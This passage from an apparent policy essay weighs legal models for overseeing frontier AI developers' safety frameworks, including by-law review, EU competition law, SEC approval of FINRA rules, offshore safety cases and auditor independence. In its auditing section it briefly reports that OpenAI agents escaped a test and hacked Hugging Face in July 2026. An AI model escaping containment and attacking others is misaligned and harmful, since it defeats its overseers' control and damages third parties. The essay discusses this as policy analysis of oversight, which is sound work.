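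Her account does explain why judges felt entitled to strike down by-laws. A guild made rules under power delegated by the Crown, so a court could ask whether it had exceeded that power. A developer that publishes a safety framework voluntarily is making a business decision and has no delegated power to exceed. But once a statute requires the framework and penalises breaches of it, the developer's text has legal effect only because of the legislature, which can attach conditions, as the Crown did.

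### How closely a court should look

A standard like "not unreasonable" can be strict or lenient depending on how far judges defer to the author of the rule. In the leading English case, *Kruse v Johnson* (1898), the court upheld a by-law that prohibited playing music in public within fifty yards of a house after a resident or constable had asked the player to stop. Lord Russell, the Chief Justice, said that a by-law was not unreasonable merely because some judges thought it went further than necessary or lacked a sensible exception. A court should strike one down only for more serious faults, such as unequal treatment of different classes of people, manifest injustice, bad faith, or oppressive interference with people's rights that no reasonable person could justify.

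Russell limited this deference to elected public bodies whose powers came with checks and safeguards. He thought courts should read their by-laws "benevolently" and trust the authorities to apply them sensibly. He wanted judges to watch private bodies "jealously", because their main purpose was to make money for shareholders. On that reasoning, courts would give a frontier developer little benefit of the doubt, however expert it was.

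Mr Justice Mathew, dissenting, listed certainty among the conditions of a valid by-law. The usual reason for requiring certainty is that a vague by-law is unfair to the people who have to obey it. A reviewer who objects to a threshold like "substantially accelerating" in a safety framework could not rely on that reason, because the developer who has to obey the framework also wrote it and benefits from the vagueness. A statute would therefore have to require certainty for the public's protection.

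A century later the House of Lords confirmed that someone accused of breaking a by-law may challenge its legality in the criminal trial. Peter Boddington had smoked in a railway carriage where British Rail's by-laws prohibited it. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Boddington v. British Transport Police*, the Lords let him argue that the by-law was unlawful but upheld it, so his conviction stood. As in Shening's case, the challenge came from the person the rule had been used against.

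### Competition law and the skating federation

A private body's rules can break general laws that don't mention its industry. The International Skating Union regulates figure skating and speed skating worldwide, and also organises competitions and sells the rights to them. Its rules required other organisers to get its approval for an event, and skaters who took part in unapproved events faced severe penalties, up to a lifetime ban at one time. Two Dutch speed skaters, Mark Tuitert and Niels Kerstholt, complained to the European Commission in 2014, and in 2017 the Commission decided that the rules broke EU competition law.

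The standard was Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between businesses, and decisions by their associations, that restrict competition. It does not mention sport. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *International Skating Union v European Commission and Others* (2023) that the rules were unlawful. They let the federation decide whether its own rivals could enter the market. The Court did not rule out such a power, but it found no guarantee that the federation would use it transparently, objectively and without discrimination, as Agence Europe's *CJEU confirms illegality of International Skating Union’s rules on authorisation of competitions* recounts.

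The Court also made the rules hard to defend. A sports federation can normally justify some restrictions by showing that they are a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, such as protecting the integrity of the sport. The Court held that this defence is not available when the object of a rule is to restrict competition. The federation could then rely only on a narrower exemption in the treaty, and only if it proved, among other things, that the rule brought benefits and that consumers got a fair share of them. As with reasonable practicability, the burden of proof fell on the body that wrote the rule and had the information.

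Under the treaty, a decision that breaches Article 101 is automatically void. The Commission had ordered the federation to end the infringement but left it to work out its own new approval rules. Of the examples here, this is probably the closest to an external standard that binds an organisation's rules without detailed regulation. The federation kept its authority over skating and could choose its own criteria, but its rules had to give outsiders a way to tell whether a refusal was fair.

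The federation also required skaters to take disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, outside the EU. A rule-maker that can choose who judges its rules has a good chance of avoiding an external standard altogether. A lower EU court had accepted the requirement, but the Court of Justice set aside that part of the judgment because skaters had no assurance that a court able to apply EU competition law would review the arbitrators' decision. Duval, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, considers this one of the least visible findings in the Court's sports rulings that day and potentially one of the most consequential.

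### Fundamental rights in the rules of online platforms

In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the terms under which Facebook removed posts and suspended accounts for breaking its rules on hate speech. The German Civil Code invalidates standard contract terms that put the other party at an unreasonable disadvantage, and the court interpreted this general clause in the light of both sides' fundamental rights. It accepted that Facebook could prohibit lawful speech. But it held the terms invalid because Facebook had not bound itself to tell users about a removal, give reasons and reconsider after hearing their reply. The users who had sued got their posts restored.

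The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has a clause of this kind for online services generally. Under Article 14(4), a service that restricts what users may do must apply its restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". It must have due regard to the rights and interests of everyone involved, including users' freedom of expression and the other rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A user can complain to the platform, go to an independent dispute body whose decisions are not binding, or sue. Regulators can investigate, and a platform that breaches the Act can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

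The clause governs how a platform applies and enforces its rules. It doesn't expressly regulate what the rules may contain or make a bad one void. A platform could therefore keep a sweeping prohibition in its terms and be at fault only when it used the prohibition disproportionately. In practice, a rule's content is hard to separate from its enforcement, because a rule that a platform can never apply proportionately is effectively void.

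Courts may also prefer to decide cases on more specific grounds. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in favour of Danny Mekić, a paying user of X whose account the company had made harder to find. It held that X had broken two narrower duties in the Act, to explain restrictions and to provide a usable point of contact. It relied on consumer law to reject a term that let X limit access to its service at any time. A judge who can decide a case on a missing explanation has little reason to address the harder question of proportionality, so case law on the general clause may develop slowly.

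### Standards a company accepts for itself

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also agreed to have an outside body, the Oversight Board, assess its decisions. The Board began hearing cases in 2020 and compares Meta's decisions with the company's stated values and with international human rights norms. Its main reference is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which it takes to mean that a restriction on speech must be clear, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The Board chooses its cases from those that users submit after exhausting Meta's own appeals and those that Meta refers.

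The powers of Meta's Oversight Board are strongest over individual posts. Meta has promised to carry out the Board's decisions on whether a particular post or account stays up, unless doing so would break the law. When the Board recommends changing a rule, Meta only has to consider the recommendation and respond publicly. The Board can examine a rule as closely as it likes, but it can't void the rule or order Meta to rewrite it.

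The Board's 2021 decision on Donald Trump's accounts shows how much it can do within those limits. It agreed that Facebook had been right to restrict him after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected to an indefinite suspension because the company's rules included no such penalty. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. In 2024 the Board advised Meta to stop automatically removing the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr", when it referred to someone on Meta's list of dangerous individuals. Meta agreed to change the rule, though it was free to refuse. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, the Board could only criticise it afterwards for acting hastily.

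Frontier developers have accepted less than this. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish frameworks setting thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A framework without thresholds would break this promise, so the commitments do restrict what a framework may contain. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments gave no one the power to reject them. When some signatories failed to publish any framework, no court could order them to.

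The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after a meeting with President Trump. Its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and whether the models behave as intended, and to give their oversight staff enough power to prevent unauthorised hacking. An independent board committee is to review reports on the controls.

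Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. The White House announced no means of enforcing it. An audit may still reveal a weak control, which may embarrass a board committee into fixing it. But if the committee does nothing, no outsider can sue under the agreement itself.

The study of earlier voluntary commitments that Bengio and colleagues cited gives some evidence of how companies treat such promises. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used each company's public disclosures to score sixteen companies on eight commitments made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

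These figures measure disclosure better than conduct, but they are still discouraging, because disclosure is the easier part and a company that had kept a promise would usually have good reason to say so. But the highest scores suggest that voluntary commitments have some value, at least when companies already want to be seen keeping them.

### Rules that demand too little of their author

The court cases show that judges can use a general clause to override a specific rule without much technical knowledge. In both cases, they could see whom the rule hurt and ask the guild or federation to justify it. The judges in Shening's case did not have to decide how to test a tailor's skill, and the Court of Justice did not have to design a skating calendar. The general clause also let them rule on restrictions that nobody had foreseen and no detailed legislation covered.

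However, almost all of these rules restricted someone other than their author. William Shepheard's 1659 treatise, the first in English on corporations, listed things a by-law could not do, including imprisoning people, taking their goods, restraining their trade and pardoning felons. Each item describes a corporation claiming too much power. None of the cases Bilder discusses involves a customer complaining that a guild's rule on unwholesome drugs was too weak.

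A lax safety framework is a rule of that second kind. It takes nothing from anyone on the day the company adopts it, and most of the people it endangers can't be identified until something goes wrong. A court would therefore struggle to find a suitable claimant, unless the law let a regulator or a member of the public bring the case without having been harmed. Shening also knew exactly what the guild had stopped him from doing, whereas the developer holds most of the facts about a capability threshold.

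Even a successful claim might achieve little. If a court only declared a developer's threshold void for vagueness, the developer would have no threshold and could release the model more freely than before. But if the law prohibited releasing certain models without a valid framework, the developer would have to write an acceptable threshold before releasing the model, and the court would not have to write one for it. The 1437 act put guilds under similar pressure, because a guild that used unlawful by-laws could lose its right to make any. A legislature that wants a general standard to bind safety frameworks should therefore decide what a developer may do while it has no valid rule.

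Timing is harder to fix. Nine years passed between the skaters' complaint and the final judgment, which is a long time in an athlete's career, but the sport survived. A frontier developer releases several models a year, so a ruling on one version of its framework would probably arrive after the company had rewritten the text and retired the model. If the rule had allowed a catastrophe in the meantime, voiding it would not help the victims. Courts can correct rules that do gradual or reversible harm, but for the risks that safety frameworks address, someone has to be able to reject an inadequate rule before the company relies on it, without waiting for an injured person to complain.

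## Approving company rules and controlling later changes

A regulator can review a company's rules before they take effect, keep a copy on file to read when it chooses, or wait to review them until there is an inspection or an accident. Coglianese and Lazer point out that Canadian fish processors needed prior approval for their food safety plans while American processors did not, apparently because the American agency had less money.

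The right choice depends partly on what companies would do if left alone. Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's response to regulation into two decisions. The firm first decides whether to plan, which means studying a hazard and writing rules to deal with it. Planning costs Cp, and a firm that skips it faces an expected penalty of P1. Once it has a plan, the firm learns M, its gain or loss from carrying the plan out, and decides whether to do so. If it doesn't, it faces an expected penalty of P2. The firm will therefore carry out a loss-making plan only if the loss is smaller than P2. It will plan only if the result it expects, minus Cp, is better than paying P1.

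If firms profit from both planning and acting on their plans, the regulator need not enforce either. If they would profit from acting but expect planning to be too expensive, the regulator only has to make them plan. If they plan voluntarily but don't want to act on what they find, it has to make them act. Coglianese and Lazer think that in most cases firms profit from neither step, so the regulator has to enforce both.

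Enforcing only the second step can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that a study will reveal a saving of $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm. Now add a 10 per cent chance that it will reveal a precaution that benefits only the public, on which the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million. The expected value becomes:

0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

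The firm will now avoid the study. If the study costs $50,000, the firm would do it only if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeded $150,000.

An AI developer that must add safeguards whenever a model reaches a threshold has a similar reason to test less, and also a reason to set the threshold high.

Coglianese and Lazer favour early review when a regulator cannot easily define an acceptable plan in advance, when firms may treat planning as a paper exercise, or when the regulator has expertise to share. Early review is harder when there are many sites to review. The American rule on chemical accident plans covers more than 15,000 facilities, but there are only about a dozen frontier AI developers. Nobody can yet define precisely what makes a developer's safety framework adequate, which also favours early review. Officials probably have less expertise to share with AI developers than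 with small food processors, though they may have classified information about weapons that developers lack.

Filing a rule without approval is cheaper than having it approved, and still records what the rule was on a given date. Reviewing the rule after an accident costs the least and gives the regulator evidence of how it worked, but such a review is little help if the accident was a catastrophe.

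### Securities rules and the SEC's deadlines

American securities law requires advance review of most rules written by self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies that make and enforce rules for their members under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), does this for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, governs how these organisations change their rules.

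The body files the proposed text with the SEC, together with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. The SEC publishes the proposal and invites comments. Within 45 days of publication it must approve the proposal, reject it or open proceedings to consider rejecting it. It may take another 45 days if it publishes its reasons or the body agrees. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses a deadline, the law treats the proposal as approved.

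The SEC must approve a rule that it finds consistent with the Act and its regulations, even if it would prefer a different one. If it cannot make that finding, it must reject the proposal. The Act requires a brokers' association to have rules designed to prevent fraud and to protect investors and the public interest, among other things. These standards are broad, and under the SEC's procedural rules the organisation that proposes a rule must show that it meets them.

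The SEC must also examine the organisation's reasoning itself. The Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees trades in stock options, planned to raise capital from the exchanges that owned it and pay them dividends. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the SEC had approved the plan by relying on the corporation's own analysis without checking it properly. The court sent the matter back to the SEC but let the plan continue in the meantime. The SEC rejected the plan in 2019, four years after its staff first approved it.

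Some changes take effect as soon as the organisation files them, including changes to fees or internal administration and interpretations of existing rules. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend the change and open full proceedings. A suspension does not affect the validity of anything already done under the new rule.

The SEC can also rewrite rules on its own initiative, though it rarely does. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that the agency may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. With this power, the SEC avoids the problem courts face when they void a lax rule and leave nothing in its place.

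### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 gas escaped and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killing 167 people. Workers had started a pump without knowing that a colleague had removed its safety valve for maintenance. A government inspector had visited weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the inspections had been too superficial to test how the company managed safety. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case for each installation, and that HSE take over regulating offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production.

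Parliament adopted this approach in its 1992 regulations, and the current version dates from 2015. The operator of a new production platform must normally submit its safety case at least six months before starting work, and may not operate until the regulator accepts it. The operator cannot treat the regulator's silence as acceptance. The safety case must show that the operator has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and controlled the risks as the law requires, which in most cases means reducing them as far as is reasonably practicable.

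Once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator must follow the procedures in it and keep it up to date. The operator must review the whole case at least every five years, or sooner if the regulator directs. A material revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it, and the operator must normally submit it three months beforehand.

No accident on a British installation since then has killed anywhere near as many people. HSE also counts oil and gas leaks serious enough that they could lead to a disaster. There were 61 in 2008/09, the fewest since HSE took over, but 85 the following year. In 2012 a well on the Elgin platform leaked gas for more than seven weeks but injured nobody.

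It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from safety cases. The government had separately required emergency valves on pipelines from 1989, and companies had their own reasons to learn from Piper Alpha. Researchers also have no comparable group of British platforms that went without safety cases. When HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found that even operators with accepted safety cases had often let equipment fall into poor condition.

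### Binding corporate rules in data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sending personal data to countries outside the EU that lack adequate protection. A multinational group can still send data to its own companies in those countries under internal data-handling rules, called binding corporate rules, that a data protection authority has approved.

Article 47 lists what the rules must contain. Much of the list only names topics, but some items restrict the content. The rules must bind every participating company and its employees, and give the people whose data the group holds rights they can enforce. A group company established in the EU must accept liability for breaches by members outside it, and can avoid that liability only by proving that the member was not responsible for the damage. The regulation doesn't specify which computer systems or training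 courses the group should use.

The lead authority sends its draft decision to the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the national authorities. The Board has eight weeks to give an opinion and can take six more. If the lead authority refuses to follow the opinion, the Board can settle the dispute with a binding decision. The regulation sets no overall deadline for the earlier exchange of drafts between the company and the authorities, and an application can easily take more than a year.

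Companies can put up with this because, while they wait, they can transfer data under standard contract clauses that the European Commission has already approved. An AI law could similarly let a developer use a strict standard framework, written by the regulator, until the regulator approved the developer's own. Braithwaite suggested ready-made rules for a different reason, to help small companies that could not be bothered to write their own. With such rules available, a slow review would not have to stop every release by a frontier developer, and the regulator would feel less pressure to approve a weak draft.

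### Stopping a company from weakening approved rules

Approval achieves little if the company can loosen its rules afterwards. The three systems limit this in different ways.

| System | Which changes need approval | What the author must explain | Which rule applies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities | All except fees, interpretations, administration and other exempt changes | The basis and purpose of the change | The old rule, unless the change is exempt |
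| British offshore safety | Material changes | How the revised case still controls major risks | The old safety case |
| EU binding corporate rules | Changes that the authorities consider serious enough | Brief reasons for the change | No fixed waiting period |

The Board's guidance on binding corporate rules requires a group to notify the authorities in advance of any change that might reduce protection or significantly affect the rules. The group can report other changes once a year. Whether a change needs advance notice therefore depends on whether it might weaken the rules, as well as on how large it is.

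A small edit can greatly weaken a rule. Google DeepMind deleted only a few words when it removed the example of doubled research speed from its threshold. Under a procedure like section 19, a developer might call such an edit an interpretation of the existing threshold and apply it at once. The regulator might have 60 days to object, but the developer could release a model in that time. An AI statute could avoid this by letting developers strengthen their commitments immediately but requiring approval for any change that might weaken them.

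Some revisions would be hard to classify, since a developer may replace one safeguard with another and claim that the new one works better. The regulator could treat such a change as a possible weakening until the developer shows otherwise. It should do the same when a developer moves a commitment to a separate document, unless changes to that document also need approval. Otherwise the developer could keep its approved framework in place but weaken the commitments it had moved out of it.

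Developers should also have to compare the new rule with the old one when they explain a change. A statement that the revision "reflects current practice" would be true of almost any revision. A more useful explanation would identify which models or decisions the change affects, what evidence has appeared since the last approval, and why the old commitment is no longer necessary. The regulator should compare each proposal with the last version it approved, not just the last version filed, because otherwise a company could weaken a commitment through a series of changes that each looked minor.

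Keeping the old rule in force during the review is probably the most valuable protection. Otherwise, a developer whose new model is about to cross a threshold could raise the threshold first. The British offshore rules prevent the equivalent move because the operator must still follow the accepted safety case. California's law is weaker on this point because it only requires a developer to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

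The old rule may occasionally be dangerous, for instance if a required test turns out to leak information about weapons. In an emergency, Section 19 lets the SEC put a rule into effect at once when this is necessary to protect investors or keep markets orderly. Because the power belongs to the SEC, an organisation cannot avoid review by declaring its own emergency.

### Braithwaite's doubts about his own model

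Braithwaite conceded that an agency would have to approve far more rules if every company wrote its own, but he argued that each set would take less work. Industry-wide rules are hard to write because a phrase that closes a loophole for one firm can open another elsewhere, whereas a rule for one company only has to fit that company.

He had some evidence from American coal mining, where companies wrote their own plans for roof control, ventilation and dust. Mine safety officials told him that most approvals took a couple of person-days. About nine in ten dust plans were just agency questionnaires that the companies had filled in. An innovative plan could take up to thirty person-days.

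Safety frameworks would resemble the innovative plans more than the questionnaires. But if a dozen developers each submitted two revisions a year, and each revision took thirty person-days to review, the reviews would take 720 person-days, a year's work for a little over three full-time staff. A national government could afford even ten times as much. Finding officials who understand the models would be harder than paying them. Braithwaite expected junior civil servants to handle most approvals by following guidelines, which seems unrealistic for frontier AI.

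If a company can get approval by completing the agency's questionnaire, its plan may also contain little of the special knowledge that justified letting it write the plan. Braithwaite hoped that regulators would approve routine plans quickly and examine unusual ones closely. He thought aviation officials had not examined flights from New Zealand to Antarctica closely enough, and that this was partly to blame for the 1979 crash on Mount Erebus.

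Another worry was that agencies would make cosy deals with individual companies. National campaigners might fight a weak pollution standard but ignore a permit for one factory. Braithwaite replied that local people sometimes care more about a particular rule than national groups do, and cited miners whose protests made the agency withdraw its approval of a roof plan. He still wanted some limits, such as the maximum level of coal dust, to be national and non-negotiable.

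His reply is weaker for AI because no local group bears most of the risk. Employees might object to a lax threshold, but many also benefit from releasing the model. Although national groups could not have followed thousands of mine plans, they could follow a dozen AI frameworks without much trouble if the regulator published each draft and allowed comments.

Braithwaite admitted that he had no satisfactory answer to the objection that companies would write loopholes into their rules. A company's lawyers would spend longer on the text than any official would. He suspected that simple rules for one company would be no easier to evade than complicated rules for everyone, but said only evidence could settle the question. Later evidence from AI has not settled it, though vague thresholds are an example of what such a loophole might look like. A company could also avoid liability by writing no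 rule at all, so Braithwaite proposed punishing companies more severely for lacking a rule than for breaking one.

He was more confident about the burden on companies. He thought a reputable firm should already have written rules, so getting approval would add only paperwork and delay. This underestimates the burden on an AI developer, because a few months' delay could matter a great deal to a company whose competitors release several models a year, especially if those competitors do not face the same review.

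### Proposals for a FINRA for AI

Several people proposed an industry body for frontier AI in 2026. In April, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) recommended giving legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that most leading developers had already joined. Congress would require developers above a certain size to join. The Forum would write binding rules for testing and safeguards, and a new federal agency would approve them. Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, argued that common rules would let developers spend more on safety without losing ground to careless competitors.

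Google published a similar plan in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body that would examine frontier models before release. The body could also slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Industry would fund it and the federal government would supervise it. Hassabis wanted it working by the end of the year.

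Within days, Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported from anonymous sources that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it. The administration had recently used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models temporarily, and developers wanted a more predictable process.

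In Thomas's second, more detailed design, published at the end of July, membership would initially cover developers with models trained on at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. In April Thomas had proposed a seat for every company, but he now wanted developers to elect their representatives, to make it harder for any one firm to push through rules that favoured it.

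The supervising agency would approve every rule. It could also tell the body to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the response was inadequate. Thomas combined two existing powers. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's standards body to propose a rule but cannot easily punish a poor proposal, while the SEC can change the rules of the bodies it supervises. An agency with both powers would not have to wait for the AI industry to decide that a subject needed a rule.

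Thomas's April proposal would let minor changes take effect at once, and its examples include updates to testing benchmarks. This is risky because a developer's duty to add safeguards may depend entirely on its model's benchmark score, and an easier pass mark could undo the rule. Benchmarks do go out of date quickly, but the body could adopt harder ones immediately and still need approval to relax a requirement.

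Unlike in Braithwaite's model, a FINRA-style body would write one set of rules for all its members. Thomas's designs focus on common rules and tests and do not include a procedure for approving each developer's safety framework. The two approaches could be combined if the industry body wrote a common standard, the supervising agency approved it, and someone then reviewed each framework against it. Ideally, the reviewers would work for the agency, but they should at least not depend on the developers.

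None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord instead of accepting a supervised body. They have since agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will still decide for themselves whether those standards are high enough.

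Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may improve the chances of legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models but could not predict what would pass under divided government. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) noted that Trump remains hostile to anything that might hold the industry back.

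Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give Congress an alternative to an industry body. The bill relies on published safety plans and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of very serious harm. This power to block does not depend on whether the developer's safety plan is adequate.

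### Capture by the industry

The obvious objection to an industry body is capture, where the companies it regulates come to control it. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for such bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. The history of FINRA's predecessor, the securities dealers' own association, lends this view some support. In 1994 economists found that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The association had failed to stop this, and the SEC later required it to give the public more seats on its board.

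In a 2014 article, Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, counted FINRA's sanctions against investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and on selling shares. He found remarkably few, although FINRA often punishes brokers who mistreat ordinary customers. Investment bankers may break fewer rules, and their corporate clients can afford to sue, so the figures do not prove capture. But the pattern is worrying for AI, because a developer with a lax threshold has no mistreated customer who will complain to the industry body.

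Thomas proposes strengthening the independent members of the board and giving the supervising agency power to act when the body does not. He also expects rivals to demand scrutiny of one another, because each rule will cost some companies more than others. This pressure should help enforce existing rules, but it helps less with writing strict ones, since every developer could gain if costs fell across the industry.

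The public and the agency could watch a dozen companies more closely than the SEC watches thousands of brokers. But with so few members, each company would be far more powerful within the body than an ordinary broker is within FINRA, and could threaten to withdraw its experts or turn its supporters in Congress against the supervisor. Thomas would reduce the companies' financial influence by charging the fee to providers of computing power. This would not remove the influence completely, because some of the largest providers, such as Google, also develop frontier models.

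FINRA also has critics who think it regulates too much. A bill in Congress would transfer its powers to the SEC. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* quotes the head of a financial technology company saying that advisers and brokers would prefer this because the SEC has fewer rules. That complaint suggests that industry does not control FINRA entirely, and it shows that firms may see a weaker government regulator as an improvement.

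Direct regulation also carries a political risk. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Thomas agrees that independence now has to come from the industry body's board, because the president can remove the heads of federal agencies at will. But the agency in his design could still approve weak rules or refuse strict ones if the president wanted it to. An independent board cannot prevent this as long as its rules need the agency's consent, which the Constitution probably requires.

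### Antitrust and the limit on private power

Competitors who agree to delay their products or exclude a rival risk breaking American antitrust law, even if they cite safety as the reason. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Silver v New York Stock Exchange* (1963), after the Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer without telling him why. The Court held that the Exchange could be liable, partly because the SEC could not review that kind of decision. In *Gordon v New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court protected the Exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust claim because the SEC had direct authority over them and had actively supervised them.

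These cases suggest that a supervised AI body would be safer than a private agreement, but Congress should write an explicit exception for safety rules. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to obtain regulations that protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The supervising agency could reduce this risk by rejecting any rule that burdens competition more than safety requires. The Exchange Act already applies a similar test to brokers' rules.

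The constitutional objection is harder to answer. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give a private body government power without adequate public control. In *Carter v Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, used this doctrine against FINRA. FINRA had accused it of breaking an earlier disciplinary order and begun a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Expulsion would have closed the firm before the SEC could review the case. In *Alpine Securities v FINRA* (2024) the D.C. Circuit held that Alpine was likely to win on this point, and barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had passed. The court let the proceeding continue. The ruling was preliminary and limited to expulsion, so FINRA kept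 most of its powers.

An AI industry body might therefore be unable to bar a developer from the market on its own authority. Whether it could suspend a single model is less clear, though a company with only one important product could argue that a suspension had the same effect as a ban. Thomas's April design let the industry body suspend models. His July design reserves suspensions after release for the government agency, which seems legally safer and may be quicker if it avoids a second review.

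Rulemaking can raise the same constitutional problem. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down a law that let a private authority write national safety rules for horse racing. The FTC could reject rules that were inconsistent with the statute, but the court thought this was not enough because the agency could not change the authority's policy choices. Congress responded by letting the FTC modify the rules, and the court upheld the rulemaking power in 2024. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment in 2025 and sent the case back, so the limits are unsettled. For now, a legislature would be wise to let the supervisor rewrite an AI body's rules as well as test them against a standard.

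Braithwaite's version is easier to defend on this ground. He noted that much of the hostility to private lawmaking came from concern that companies would regulate their competitors. A developer that writes its own framework regulates only itself, and a government agency would decide whether to approve the framework. If Congress wanted to avoid the constitutional dispute, it could have an agency review each developer's framework without creating an industry body.

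## Checking that a company follows its rules, and acting on breaches

An agency that has approved a developer's framework still has to find out whether the developer follows it. Most of the evidence is inside the company, in test results, internal messages and the minutes of the committee that approved the release. The people who can read it usually depend on the company in some way, and independent reviewers usually see much less of it.

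| Who checks | What they can see | Pressure on them |
|---|---|---|
| Internal compliance staff | Almost everything, as it happens | Managers decide their pay and promotion |
| Auditors the company hires | What the company agrees to show them | The company can hire someone else next time |
| Auditors the state assigns | What the law makes the company show them | They may want other work or jobs from the industry |
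| Government inspectors | What their legal powers and expertise let them find | Small budgets and political interference |
| Whistleblowers | Their own part of the company's work | Dismissal and damage to their careers |

Braithwaite proposed protecting internal compliance staff by requiring their director to report to the agency whenever management overruled them. This requirement helps only with open disagreements, and a compliance officer who expects to be overruled may never object. American aviation regulators have relied on insiders even more, letting some Boeing employees inspect the company's aircraft on the government's behalf.

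People with no inside access to a company can still catch some breaches, such as a failure to publish a promised document. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for the danger of losing control of a model. Judging whether a published assessment is accurate does require inside access.

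Auditors who get access by invitation depend on the developer's goodwill. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and METR investigated. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and worked with a model from the same family as the one in the attack. A METR employee, Rif Saurous, later told state senators that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR may well have resisted that pressure, but a public scheme shouldn't have to rely on auditors doing so.

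Government inspectors don't rely on the companies they inspect for repeat business. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's 2025 law as trusting developers to design their own practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. But officials who can't tell a good test from a bad one will learn little from the results, and may not know which results to ask for. Whistleblowers can help them work out what to ask for. The same law protects employees who report certain risks or breaches, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Employees still have to recognise a breach before they can report it, which is hard when the framework lets managers act "as appropriate".

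### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Indian factories. The state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

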